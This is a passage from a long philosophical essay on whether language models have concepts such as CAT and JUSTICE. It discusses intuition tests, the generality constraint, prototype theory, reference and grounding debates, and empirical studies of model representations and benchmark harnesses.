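The process resembles what Socrates does with his companions, except that Bealer thinks it can succeed. It also explains why the example of the mad friend's weapons works against Cephalus' definition of justice. Returning the weapons seems unjust to everyone present, even though none of them can say what justice is. But Bealer's test is hard to apply to justice, because people who have thought about it for decades still disagree. He could reply that they haven't thought for long enough or that some of them don't fully understand the concept, but nobody can finish the process to find out. It is also unclear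 how the polygon test would apply to cats, because nobody could discover by reflection alone that a genet isn't a cat.

An intuition in Bealer's sense is conscious, so a machine without consciousness would fail his test however good its answers were. Researchers can drop that condition and test only whether a system's immediate judgements about cases are reliable and improve when it reconsiders them, though this is a weaker test than Bealer's.

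### The generality constraint

The British philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a different requirement, the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). If you can think that Mittens is hungry and that Rex is asleep, you must also be able to think that Mittens is asleep and that Rex is hungry. In general, anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can think that *a* is G.

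Combining is a test of having a concept because the thought that Mittens is hungry should have two parts, each of which can occur in other thoughts. Someone who could think that Mittens was hungry, but couldn't think it of any other animal, would have only a response to one situation and not a separate concept of hunger.

The constraint suggests a way to tell concepts from memorised sentences. Pairing each of ten names with each of ten descriptions gives 100 possible thoughts. A learner with the 20 concepts could think all of them, but one who had memorised 60 of them whole could not think the other 40.

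Evans allowed an exception for combinations that make no sense. Someone who can think that a verdict is just and that a cat is asleep doesn't have to be able to think that the verdict is asleep. Even with this exception, the constraint may be too strong. *The generality of particular thought* raises objections to two arguments for Evans's constraint and offers a new argument for a weaker version. A weaker constraint seems sensible if we want to say that animals and young children have concepts, since their thoughts may combine less freely than adults' do.

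A language model can write "Rex is hungry" or almost any other combination of familiar words. But the constraint is about thoughts, and writing the sentence doesn't settle whether the model has the thought. A more informative test is to give the model a new combination and see whether it applies that combination to the right cases.

### Definitions and prototypes

If concepts combine so easily, they should have a structure that makes this possible. In the classical theory, that structure is a definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* explains that such a definition gives conditions that every actual or possible instance must meet, and that anything that meets them all counts as one. BACHELOR, for example, would consist of UNMARRIED and MAN. The theory makes combining easy, because a tall bachelor is anything that meets the conditions for both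 TALL and BACHELOR. It also uses the same conditions to explain how we learn a concept, how we sort things with it and what it applies to.

But as Fodor pointed out, hardly any everyday concepts seem to have such definitions. Philosophers had long defined knowledge as justified true belief when Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963, and they still haven't agreed on a replacement. The classical theory also doesn't explain why people think apples are more typical fruit than plums and are quicker to say that apples are fruit, since both meet the conditions for being a fruit.

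In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and others developed prototype theory as an alternative. A prototype is a summary of the typical members of a category, and a thing belongs to the category if it shares enough of their features. The following toy prototype for CAT gives each feature a weight, and an animal's score is the sum of the weights of the features it has.

| Feature | Weight | Tabby | Sphynx (a hairless cat) | Fox |
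|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Whiskers | 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pointed ears | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Long tail | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meows | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Score** | | **10** | **6** | **7** |

The scores explain why a tabby seems a better example of a cat than a sphynx does. But the fox scores higher than the sphynx, so any pass mark that counts the sphynx as a cat also counts the fox. If we raise the weight for meowing to 5, the tabby scores 12, the sphynx 8 and the fox 7, and a pass mark of 8 sorts all three correctly. A sphynx that has lost its voice would then score only 3 and fail, although it is still a cat.

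People don't make this mistake when they have time to think. When psychologists describe a dog that a surgeon has altered to look like a raccoon, most people, including children, say it is still a dog. Prototypes seem to explain our quick judgements better than our considered ones. Justice is similar. Returning borrowed property to an owner who asks for it is a typical just act. Returning the mad friend's weapons has all the typical features, but it is unjust.

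Prototypes also combine badly. A typical pet is furry and affectionate, and a typical fish is perhaps grey and lives in the sea. Putting these together gives something like a furry grey sea creature, but a typical pet fish is a goldfish. Being brightly coloured is typical of pet fish but not of pets or fish in general, so we couldn't work it out from the two prototypes. Some combinations have no prototype. People understand the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, "chairs that were purchased on a Wednesday", without having a typical Wednesday-bought chair in mind, because there isn't one.

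One reply is that a concept has a prototype for quick sorting and a "core" for considered judgements and for combining. This only helps if someone can say what the core is. If it is a definition, the problem remains that hardly anyone can find definitions. On another view, the core is more like a small scientific theory, for example that dogs have some hidden nature that surgery doesn't change. Some philosophers think instead that each of us has several concepts of cat for different purposes. They have to explain why these are all concepts of *cats*, since one based on a prototype might exclude the voiceless sphynx while another would include it.

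### Do language models group things as people do?

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared more than 40 language models with data from classic experiments, including Rosch's. People in those experiments had rated how well 1,049 items, such as "robin" and "chair", fitted 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. The researchers used a standard program to group the items by each model's numerical representations of them, then compared these groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer.

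This is fairly good agreement, but small, older models can achieve it. BERT, a small model from 2018, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, which are older still and give each word a single fixed list of numbers, did about as well as recent models. A system can apparently learn to group words roughly as people do from simple statistics about which words occur together, so grouping words correctly is weak evidence of having the concepts.

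The models did worse on typicality. The researchers measured how similar a model's numbers for "robin" were to its numbers for "bird", and checked whether the most similar items were also the ones people rated most typical. A correlation of 1 would mean the model and people ranked the items in the same order. BERT reached 0.38, but most models of the kind used in chatbots were below 0.15. The layers best for grouping items were usually worse for typicality.

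Shani and colleagues conclude that language models, in compressing information, lose distinctions that people keep. They also found that the models' groups were always more efficient than human categories, on a measure that rewards a small number of compact groups. The comparison may be unfair, since the grouping program is designed to find compact groups and people use categories for other purposes. The typicality result is also indirect, because a model could correctly rank robins as more typical birds than penguins even if its numbers for "robin" and "bird" weren't especially close. The method needs access to a model's internal numbers, so the researchers couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

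*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* found closer agreement with people by giving the model more information. The researchers used a "reverse dictionary" task, in which the model reads a description, such as "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky", and has to supply the word it describes (here, "moon"). LLaMA3-70B, which was trained only to predict text, gave exactly the right word 80% of the time after one example of the task and 89% after 24 examples.

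The researchers also checked whether the model was just copying. They gave it an example that paired a description with a meaningless label, then asked about the same description. When this was the only example, the model repeated the label. As they added correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word instead. Simply looking up the description would not explain this change.

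They then compared the model's internal state after each description with several kinds of human judgement:

- **Categories.** Comparing each object with the average for each category, much as prototype theory suggests, put 91% of objects in the category that people had chosen.
- **Features.** People had rated things on scales such as how fast different animals are. The model's states strongly predicted these ratings for 48 of 52 combinations of category and feature, with a median correlation of 0.82.
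- **Similarity.** Given three objects, the model's states picked the same odd one out as people did 52% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, and people agree with one another so imperfectly that the best possible score was about 68%. The model did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture.

The results for features are the most relevant to inferring. Someone who knows that cheetahs are very fast but only middling in size can draw conclusions about cheetahs that a parrot can't. We would expect the weakness on colour and texture in a system that has only read about them. The researchers also tried the reverse dictionary on less concrete words, but they say the method still needs extending to abstract concepts, so we can learn little from the study about JUSTICE. They add that models may not use these internal states when generating ordinary text.

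These findings don't contradict those of Shani and colleagues, who gave the models the names of things rather than descriptions of them, and tested typicality rather than particular features. Besides, someone can probably share our concepts without sharing our sense of what is typical. A person brought up in Antarctica might think that penguins were the most typical birds, and would still have the concept BIRD.

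### Learning made-up rules

In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) tested whether models can form new concepts out of old ones. They adapted an experiment in which people had to work out the meaning of an invented word, such as "wudsy", from examples. Each person or model was shown up to five objects at a time, varying in size, colour and shape, said which were wudsy, and learned the right answers before seeing the next set. For models, text such as "medium blue rectangle" replaced the pictures.

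In 34 of the 112 rules, whether an object was wudsy depended only on its own features, as in "blue or small". The other 78 involved relations to the rest of the set, as in "the same colour as another object". Accuracy on the last quarter of the objects was as follows.

| Learner | Rules about one object | Rules about relations |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 74% |
| Gemma-7B | 97% | 78% |

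Loo and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to state its rule each time. For rules about one object, its sorting fitted its stated rule 96% of the time, which suggests that both came from the same source. But its final rule was equivalent to the right one in only 44% of cases. For rules about relations, it never found the right one. When the rule was "the same colour as another object", GPT-4 proposed "large circle or medium triangle or (small circle and (not green))", which fitted 39% of the examples. It seems to have combined features of earlier wudsy objects instead of identifying a relation between objects.

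This is a weakness by Evans's standard, because GPT-4 had the words "same", "colour" and "another" but didn't combine them. People might do the same, though. The earlier experiment asked people for their rules, but their answers were too vague to analyse. Loo and colleagues suggest that people may also avoid rules about relations because they don't expect a sorting task to contain them.

The researchers then trained a small part of Gemma-7B on people's answers, including their mistakes. On new lists of objects, the model's answers explained 85% of the variation in people's answers, a better fit than a program with built-in logical concepts achieved. Training on the *correct* answers instead made the model more accurate, but its answers explained only 58% of the variation, so learning the rules doesn't fully account for the better fit.

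The fit was about as good for 20 rules left out of the training, which combined the same logical parts in new ways. But when the researchers trained the model on a rule about the colour that the *fewest* objects had, its fit to people on the matching rule about the *most* common colour rose only from 0 to 0.22. The model recombined familiar parts well, but was much worse at applying a new part in a slightly different setting. The models in this study are several generations old, so their failures are poor evidence about current systems.

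### New rules in ARC-AGI-3

A more recent test is ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation. Without instructions, an AI agent has to explore unfamiliar games, work out their rules and goals, and plan what to do (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). A system can't do this by remembering the answer to a similar question.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, which is the software that passes each state of the game to the model, carries out its moves and determines what it can remember. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that the model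 can reuse earlier work.

The harness affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7% in the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also corrects a comparison it had published between 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%.

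Sol's score depended on the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol completed all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense its history.

A low score in the Standard harness is therefore weak evidence that a model can't form the concepts a game requires. A person who kept forgetting their own reasoning would also do badly, but we wouldn't say they lacked the concepts. The high score is good evidence that the model and the adapter *together* can learn new rules and use them. One could argue that the model alone deserves the credit, because the adapter contains nothing about any particular game and only preserves what the model has worked out. That seems right, though OpenAI designed those memory features for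 its own models.

ARC Prize also reports that Astra wrote down the workings of unfamiliar games as logical rules, invented its own shorthand to keep track of them, and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This is much closer to what Evans had in mind than GPT-4's lists of features. But the games have definite rules, and a player finds out whether a move has worked, while nobody gets that kind of feedback on whether a verdict was just.

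### Shea on concepts and special-purpose systems

The tests so far treat thinking as if it could happen entirely in words or symbols. In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, a reply to commentaries on his book, Nicholas Shea argues that human thinking also uses special-purpose systems, such as those for vision, movement, navigation and evaluation, and that concepts link these systems to general-purpose reasoning. If someone asks whether a cat could get under a gate, you might picture the cat flattening itself and see whether it fits. Your concept CAT lets you draw on your visual system and use the result in your reasoning, an ability Shea calls "plug-and-play".

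He thinks that combining the two kinds of thinking helps people with the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of the many things they know are relevant to a situation. Dealing with this problem also depends on other abilities, including working memory, control of attention and a shared mental space in which results from different systems fit together into a single picture.

Sarah Fisher, one of the commentators, points out that language models seem to lack many of these special-purpose systems. Shea agrees that current chatbots don't think in this mixed way, and calls it a deep difference from people. But he is cautious about how far the difference goes. A language model may learn from text which colours are similar, and he wonders whether it would then have a special-purpose representation of colour that it could use for simulations. Developers can also give models pictures,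 video or control of a robot. He says such systems could soon fit everything together into a single representation of the situation, or this could be far beyond them.

Shea regards "concept" as a theoretical term with several useful definitions, and he doesn't conclude that language models have no concepts. A narrow definition might require only the ability to combine representations freely, and would include young children, some computer systems and perhaps some animals. A broad one might require everything he finds in human thinking. He even allows that free combination might not be essential. He recommends saying which abilities one means and what they explain.

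Current systems clearly pass the sorting test for everyday kinds of thing. They draw ordinary inferences well, though less well where colour and texture matter. They can combine concepts in ways that are new to them, but how well they do so varies with the kind of rule and with how much of their own reasoning they can keep. It is disputed whether having a concept also requires conscious intuitions, a human sense of what is typical, or links to vision and movement. Someone who requires only sorting, inferring and combining has good reason to say that the best current language models have the concept CAT, while someone who also requires conscious intuitions can accept the same test results and deny it.

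## What makes a concept a concept of cats

Even if a language model does well on tests of sorting, inferring and combining, we may not know what its internal states are about. Suppose a network has a state that becomes active whenever a prompt mentions cats. The state might stand for cats, or it might stand for the word "cat", since the word is what the network receives. An image classifier's "cat" output could likewise be about cats, pictures of cats, or furry shapes with pointed ears. In ordinary use these occur together, so we can't tell which of them the output is about from the occasions when it becomes active.

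Philosophers say that a word or concept *refers* to the thing it is about, and AI researchers use "grounding" for whatever connects the two.

### Robot cats and Twin Earth

One answer is that a concept refers to whatever fits the thinker's description. On this view, my concept CAT is about cats because I believe that cats are furry animals that meow and catch mice, and cats fit this description best. In 1962 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a counterexample. Suppose we discover that every cat that ever existed was a robot controlled from Mars. If the description determined what the concept refers to, we would have to conclude that there had never been any cats. Putnam thought we would say instead that cats had turned out not to be animals. People would have been thinking about cats for thousands of years while being badly wrong about them.

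If Martians had instead replaced all the cats with robots last night, most of us would say that the cats were gone. The description fits the robots equally well in both stories, so the difference in our answers must come from which things people were dealing with when they learned and used the word.

Putnam (1975) makes the same point with two thinkers who are alike on the inside. He imagines Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a different compound that looks and tastes like H<sub>2</sub>O. In 1750, when nobody on either planet knew any chemistry, a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth had the same experiences and said the same things, yet one was talking about H<sub>2</sub>O and the other about XYZ. We can also imagine a planet whose furry mouse-catchers differ from our cats in anatomy and ancestry.

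Externalism is the view that the world outside a thinker helps to determine what their thoughts are about. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever apply it to AI in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), where they say that examining a system's internal computation is the wrong way to find out what its representations are about. If they are right, someone who knew every number in a network might still not know whether one of its states was about cats or about the creatures on the other planet.

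What a person's words and concepts refer to can also depend on other people. Putnam said that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he relied on experts who could. Tyler Burge imagined a patient who relies on doctors in the same way and believes he has arthritis in his thigh. The belief is false, because arthritis affects only joints. Burge then imagined the same patient, with the same history and sensations, in a community whose doctors use "arthritis" for a wider range of complaints, including his. There his belief would be true, but it would be about a different condition.

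Externalism makes concepts easier to have because having a concept of cats doesn't depend on being able to explain what makes something a cat. Most people who think about cats couldn't explain why a genet isn't one. On this view, a machine can also have a concept of cats despite being mistaken about them, but it must have the right sort of connection to cats. Philosophers disagree about what that connection is.

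### The octopus on the cable

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system that learns only from text has no such connection. They imagined two English speakers on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus listens in. It knows no English, but it spots patterns so well that it learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. It has never seen the things they discuss, and couldn't pick out the right one if someone showed it several. If one islander then invented a catapult and described it, Bender and Koller think the octopus would have no idea what a catapult was.

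This story combines the question of whether the octopus could recognise a catapult or work out how to use one with the question of whether "catapult" refers to catapults when the octopus sends it. Putnam could refer to elms even though he couldn't recognise one. Cappelen and Dever (2025) make this reply in *Going Whole Hog* and call picking out the referent "an insane standard". They are right that it is a bad test of reference, but it doesn't follow that the octopus refers to anything. Putnam took part in a community that could correct him, and the islanders don't know that the octopus is there.

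Cappelen and Dever also think we shouldn't begin with thought experiments. When someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it tells them that the capital is Paris. Cappelen and Dever think we know from observation that ChatGPT tells people this, and that we can be more confident of it than of any theory of reference, so a good theory has to explain it. This approach is reasonable for human speech but less convincing for chatbots, because users observe only a useful string of words, and sceptics agree that the string is useful.

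Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), reach no firm verdict on the octopus. They suggest that a sufficiently intelligent octopus could form hypotheses about what was producing the messages, as scientists did about microscopic things they couldn't see. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Adam Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of symbols generated by a hidden process. The networks received only the symbols but developed internal states that tracked how likely the process was to be in each hidden condition. So a network can gain information about the process that generates symbols by learning from the symbols alone, although the process in this experiment was far simpler than the world behind English text.

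### From cats to text to network

According to simple causal theories, a state is about cats if cats cause it in the right way. Cats don't act on a language model directly, but Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats cause people to write about cats, and that this writing causes the model's states. A long causal chain need not prevent reference, since we can refer to Plato even though our only contact with him is through texts.

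The text comes between the cat and the network in the chain, so the network's state might be about the text instead of the cat. Adding a camera shortens the chain, but an image still comes between the cat and the network. In human vision, a pattern of light on the retina likewise comes between the cat and the thought, so if a state could only be about the nearest link, people couldn't think about cats either.

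Jerry Fodor tried to explain what links a concept to the things it is about, while allowing for mistakes. A mule with painted stripes may make someone think "zebra". If a concept were about everything that triggers it, ZEBRA would be about both zebras and painted mules, and the person would not be mistaken. Fodor answered that painted mules trigger ZEBRA only because zebras do, while zebras would trigger it even if painted mules did not, so the concept is about zebras.

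This test suggests that a text-only language model's state is about the word "cat" and not about cats. Cats affect the model only because words about cats do, whereas the words would still affect it if cats stopped causing anyone to write them. But the same argument would imply that a person's concept is about a pattern on the retina. It fails for people partly because a cat produces different patterns when seen from different sides, so there is no single pattern for the concept to be about. A network's state might similarly respond to "cat", the Spanish "gato" and a description of a purring pet that never names it. The word "cat" would then be a poor candidate for what the state is about.

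In their earlier book, Cappelen and Dever proposed that a system can refer to the main causal source of its training information. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that millions of people share the name Muhammad, while a model has one list of numbers for the name. By this proposal, if a famous boxer is the main source of that list, a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer.

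This objection doesn't account for how the list changes with context. As Schüle (2024) explains in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, a transformer gives "play" different numbers in "the children play" and "theatrical play". A model could therefore have one state for the boxer and another for the customer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's stronger objection is that effects don't in general represent their causes. A cat may be the main cause of the scratches on a sofa, but the scratches aren't about the cat.

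### Can a system defer without intending to?

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, base their case on the history of words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt an example from them in which Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel actually proved it. When Lucy repeats the claim to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, because she picked up his name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model can pick up reference in the same way, because its training text consists of words that people have already used to talk about things.

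Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism but point to a condition set by Saul Kripke, one of its founders. Someone who picks up a name must *intend* to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. If I hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to my pet aardvark, I am not referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be minimal, since many speakers couldn't put it into words, and amounts to little more than intending to take part in a language community. They know of no clear argument that models can have this intention, or that they can't.

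Hattiangadi and Schoubye try to supply one. They first argue that meaning often requires more specific intentions. Sita sees a sports bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." What she says is false because she means the animal, even though everyone else can see the object and takes her to be talking about it. She needn't have put this intention into words, even to herself. It is enough that her concept of the animal explains why she spoke.

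They then argue that nothing in a language model plays this role. Its tokens often don't match units of meaning. A transformer can process sequences of amino acids or brain scans as easily as sentences, so nothing in its numbers marks them as language. Training adjusts the model to predict tokens, and chance affects which token it produces. Sita might also choose between several wordings, but they would all express the same thought.

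None of this seems decisive. Nerve cells use similar signals for sounds and smells, yet people mean things by sounds. The point about training comes close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, because a system trained to predict tokens may develop other abilities to do that. It is partly an empirical question whether a model has a state that explains its use of "bat" the way Sita's concept explains hers. Researchers can investigate it by altering candidate states and observing what the model then writes.

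If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a chatbot's answer is like a trail that an ant happens to leave in the shape of an English sentence. In their terms, readers supply "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the answer, and they can still learn things this way. But the answer, unlike the trail, resembles English because of what English speakers have written. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald therefore compare models to photocopiers, which produce meaningful copies without intending anything.

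Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with another imaginary language. Its sentences have the same grammar as English and occur in the same patterns, but they mean very different things. A model trained on this language would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models aren't sensitive to meaning. An externalist can answer that this case is like Twin Earth. The man in 1750 would have been the same inside if his rivers had contained XYZ, but his word "water" still referred to H<sub>2</sub>O. Likewise, the two models' words could refer to different things even if the models were identical.

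Perhaps deference doesn't require an intention. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that the clearest sign of deference is a disposition to adjust one's use of a concept to match that of experts. In his example, a medical chatbot calls a felt-pen mark a "tattoo" and changes how it uses the word after the user corrects it. This disposition also distinguishes Kripke's cases, since someone talking about the emperor Napoleon will accept correction from a historian, while the aardvark's owner won't.

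Current chatbots often accept such corrections, but they may lose them when the conversation ends. A chatbot that also accepts wrong corrections is not deferring to experts. So by Butlin's standard, a system can defer without intending to, but it must be selective about whom it follows.

### What a state is for

Ruth Millikan and others developed another group of theories, in which what a state is about depends on its function. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to. Similarly, a state can have the function of tracking cats even when a fox sets it off, so the state can be wrong. In animals, natural selection supplies the functions. For example, toads have a state that responds to small, dark, moving things, and selection favored it because it helped toads catch flies. If the state is about flies, a toad that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. Karen Neander thinks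 it is about small, dark, moving things, in which case the toad represented the pellet correctly, even though the pellet isn't food.

Goldstein and Levinstein think training can take the place of natural selection. Training keeps weights that reduce error, so the resulting states have the function of doing whatever reduced it. Changes to the weights aren't random, as mutations are, but both processes produce states with functions they can perform or fail to perform.

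Training would have counted it as an error for an image classifier to label a fox "cat", which is a reason to think its concept is of cats rather than furry shapes. It is harder to tell whether the concept is of cats or of *pictures* of cats. If people also labelled drawings and photographs of toy cats as "cat", training would have rewarded the classifier for applying that label to images made with no cat present.

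Butlin distinguishes two kinds of language system by their function. GPT-3's only function was to continue text, so he concludes that it represented words and not the things they refer to. It correctly answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test without being given any examples. But to say who was king of England before John, it only needed to represent that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. People could use GPT-3 for other purposes, but on Butlin's view only the purposes that shaped a system count, just as using a shoe to drive in a nail doesn't make it a hammer. A chatbot designed to diagnose rashes, by contrast, succeeds only if its diagnosis is correct, so it can represent rashes even though it never sees any skin.

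One could reply, as Goldstein and Levinstein do to a similar argument, that a model might represent the world as a means of predicting text. Natural selection favours toads that leave more offspring, but toads do this by catching flies, so some of the states in a toad's head can be about flies rather than offspring. Similarly, if keeping track of cats helps a model to predict what people write about them, some of the model's states could have the function of keeping track of cats.

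In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière distinguish five kinds of grounding. They think the important kind is referential grounding, which connects a representation to the world and not merely to other representations. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) reports that they think some models trained only on text achieve referential grounding through their causal history. They think further training with human feedback plays a large part, though some models can do without it in limited domains. Feedback matters on a function-based account because people tend to prefer true answers. If the raters know that cats can't taste sugar, training will favour weights that get this right.

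Schüle disagrees about feedback. He thinks this training mainly controls a model's output and leaves its semantic abilities largely unchanged, and he points out that earlier models had similar abilities without feedback training. This may be true, but on a function-based account, the reason the weights were kept matters as well as how much they changed.

Most current chatbots have had such training, and many have learned from more than text, so they are closer to Butlin's medical chatbot than to GPT-3. But feedback rewards what raters *believe* about cats, so a state might have the function of tracking raters' opinions rather than cats. This worry is not very serious for cats, because a rater can look up the facts and mark down an answer that merely sounded right, but it is more serious for justice.

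Mollo and Millière decline to say whether models understand language, so *Meaning and understanding in large language models* asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Grounding may achieve fairly little by itself. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature, but to have a concept, a system must also be able to use it in inferences and new combinations.

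### Relations among concepts, and concepts we don't have

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defend language models by arguing that a concept gets its meaning from its role, that is, its relations to other concepts, and that a model can learn these relations from text without contact with the world. Experiments by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick offer some support. They gave GPT-3, which had learned only from text, a few examples that paired the names of reddish colours with the numbers computers use for them, and it could then match blues to their numbers too. The model seems to have already learned how colours are related, so that a few examples were enough to connect the whole set of colours to the numbers.

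Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the relations between concepts fit too many things to settle what the concepts refer to. An electrical circuit that lets current through only when two switches are on follows the same pattern as the word "and", but it doesn't mean "and". The relations between CAT, MOUSE and DOG in a model would fit the creatures of a Twin Earth just as well as they fit ours. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure alone doesn't settle reference, and suggest combining it with other conditions. A causal history that leads back to our cats would rule out the Twin Earth creatures.

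So far the candidates have all been things we have words for. Cappelen and Dever point out that an AI system might have concepts that no human has. In their example, a system searches medical records, weather data and other data to find out why people in a community are dying younger. It groups together some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. These may carry an unknown disease, or what they have in common may not correspond to any human category.

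Cappelen and Dever also mention work from 2023 in which researchers used GPT-4 to describe what single neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, respond to. GPT-4's best description of one neuron was "truth, skin, or sun". Cappelen and Dever don't treat this as proof of an alien concept, since the neuron might have several separate functions. Still, it is a reason for caution about a state that responds to cats. That state could be about a wider category that we have never named, and tests that used only cats, dogs and sofas might not reveal this.

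### Rating the smell of a flower

Many people doubt that a system could learn what a flower is without seeing or smelling one. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested how much language models can learn about such things. They took about 4,400 words that people had already rated on 18 scales and asked four models to rate them, using nearly the same instructions people had received. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone, and GPT-4 and Gemini from text and images.

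The researchers tested whether each model's ratings agreed with individual people's ratings less than those people agreed with one another. The table shows how often they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Kind of scale | Example | GPT-4 | The other three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not about a particular sense or movement | How exciting or calming is "flower"? | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
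| Senses | How much do you experience a flower by smelling? | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Movement | How much do you experience a flower through actions of the torso? | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

The models' ratings differed little from people's for feelings and general impressions, more for the senses and most for movement. Xu and colleagues also compared how the ratings grouped words, for example whether "pasta" was closer to "noodles" than to "roses", though pasta and roses may both smell strongly. Models and people again agreed most on the scales that didn't concern the senses or movement.

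The models trained on images agreed more closely with people on visual scales and on some related ones, such as touch. This suggests that learning from images can improve a model's ratings for other senses too. But Gemini was also trained on images, and it didn't match human agreement on any of the six sensory scales. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways besides its use of images, so images may not explain all of its advantage.

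These models are now several generations old. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, mostly on abstract words such as "justice". When models rated words on 14 scales, the best model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.89 between groups of people, and larger models did better. Models did much worse when asked for four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. The study sorted the answers into kinds, such as emotions, social situations and word associations, and checked whether models and people gave the same kinds of answer for the same words. No model scored above 0.37, compared with about 0.97 between groups of people, and larger models were not reliably better. The models gave more word associations and fewer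 emotions than people did.

Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models have much of this information but don't use it as people do unless someone asks. That also suggests a limit to Xu and colleagues' ratings study. Its example instructions asked the models how exciting *human beings* find each word, so a model could do well by knowing what people say about flowers.

Both studies measure what a learner associates with a word, not what the word refers to. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, would presumably have rated "red" differently from most people, but she could still use the word to talk about red things. A model's poor ratings for the smell of flowers don't show that its word "flower" refers to something else. Perfect ratings wouldn't show that it refers to flowers either, because people on Twin Earth would give the same ratings for plants that aren't flowers.

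## What neural networks have learned about cats

Asking whether a network's cat state refers to cats or to pictures of cats assumes that the network has a single state for cats. It might instead have separate states for tabbies, kittens and the furniture cats sit on, with nothing to unite them. Accurate classification doesn't show which is the case. ImageNet, for years the standard collection of labelled pictures, has labels for tabby, tiger, Persian, Siamese and Egyptian cats but none for domestic cats in general, so a network can learn all five labels without being given the information that they belong together.

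### The cat unit of 2012

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2012), Quoc Le and colleagues at Google and Stanford described a network that learned a unit that responds to cats without being given any labels. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained the network on these frames for three days, using 1,000 machines. The network was an autoencoder, trained to turn each picture into an internal code and then rebuild the picture from that code.

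Afterwards, the researchers showed the network labelled pictures and looked for units that responded to particular contents. One unit responded most to cat faces, and its activity alone separated them from other pictures with about 75% accuracy. This is only a modest improvement on answering "not a cat" every time, which would have scored about 65% because about 35% of the test pictures showed cats.

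The result still showed that a network can start to group cats together just by training on many pictures. But the unit responded to cats' faces rather than whole cats, and it missed many of those faces. The researchers also picked it because it scored best among a large number of units, which tends to inflate the score.

### Features and how researchers find them

Examining single units turned out to be a poor way to find concepts. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, described a unit in an image classifier that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, so nobody could tell from that unit alone whether a picture showed a cat or a car.

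A likely reason is that networks have to represent more things than they have units. They can do this with directions, which are particular mixtures of activity across many units. Suppose a layer has only two units and has to represent whether a text is about cats, bridges or taxes. It can use three directions 120° apart: (1, 0) for cats, (−0.5, 0.87) for bridges and (−0.5, −0.87) for taxes. To find how far the layer's activity points in one of these directions, we multiply each unit's activity by the matching number in the direction and add the results.

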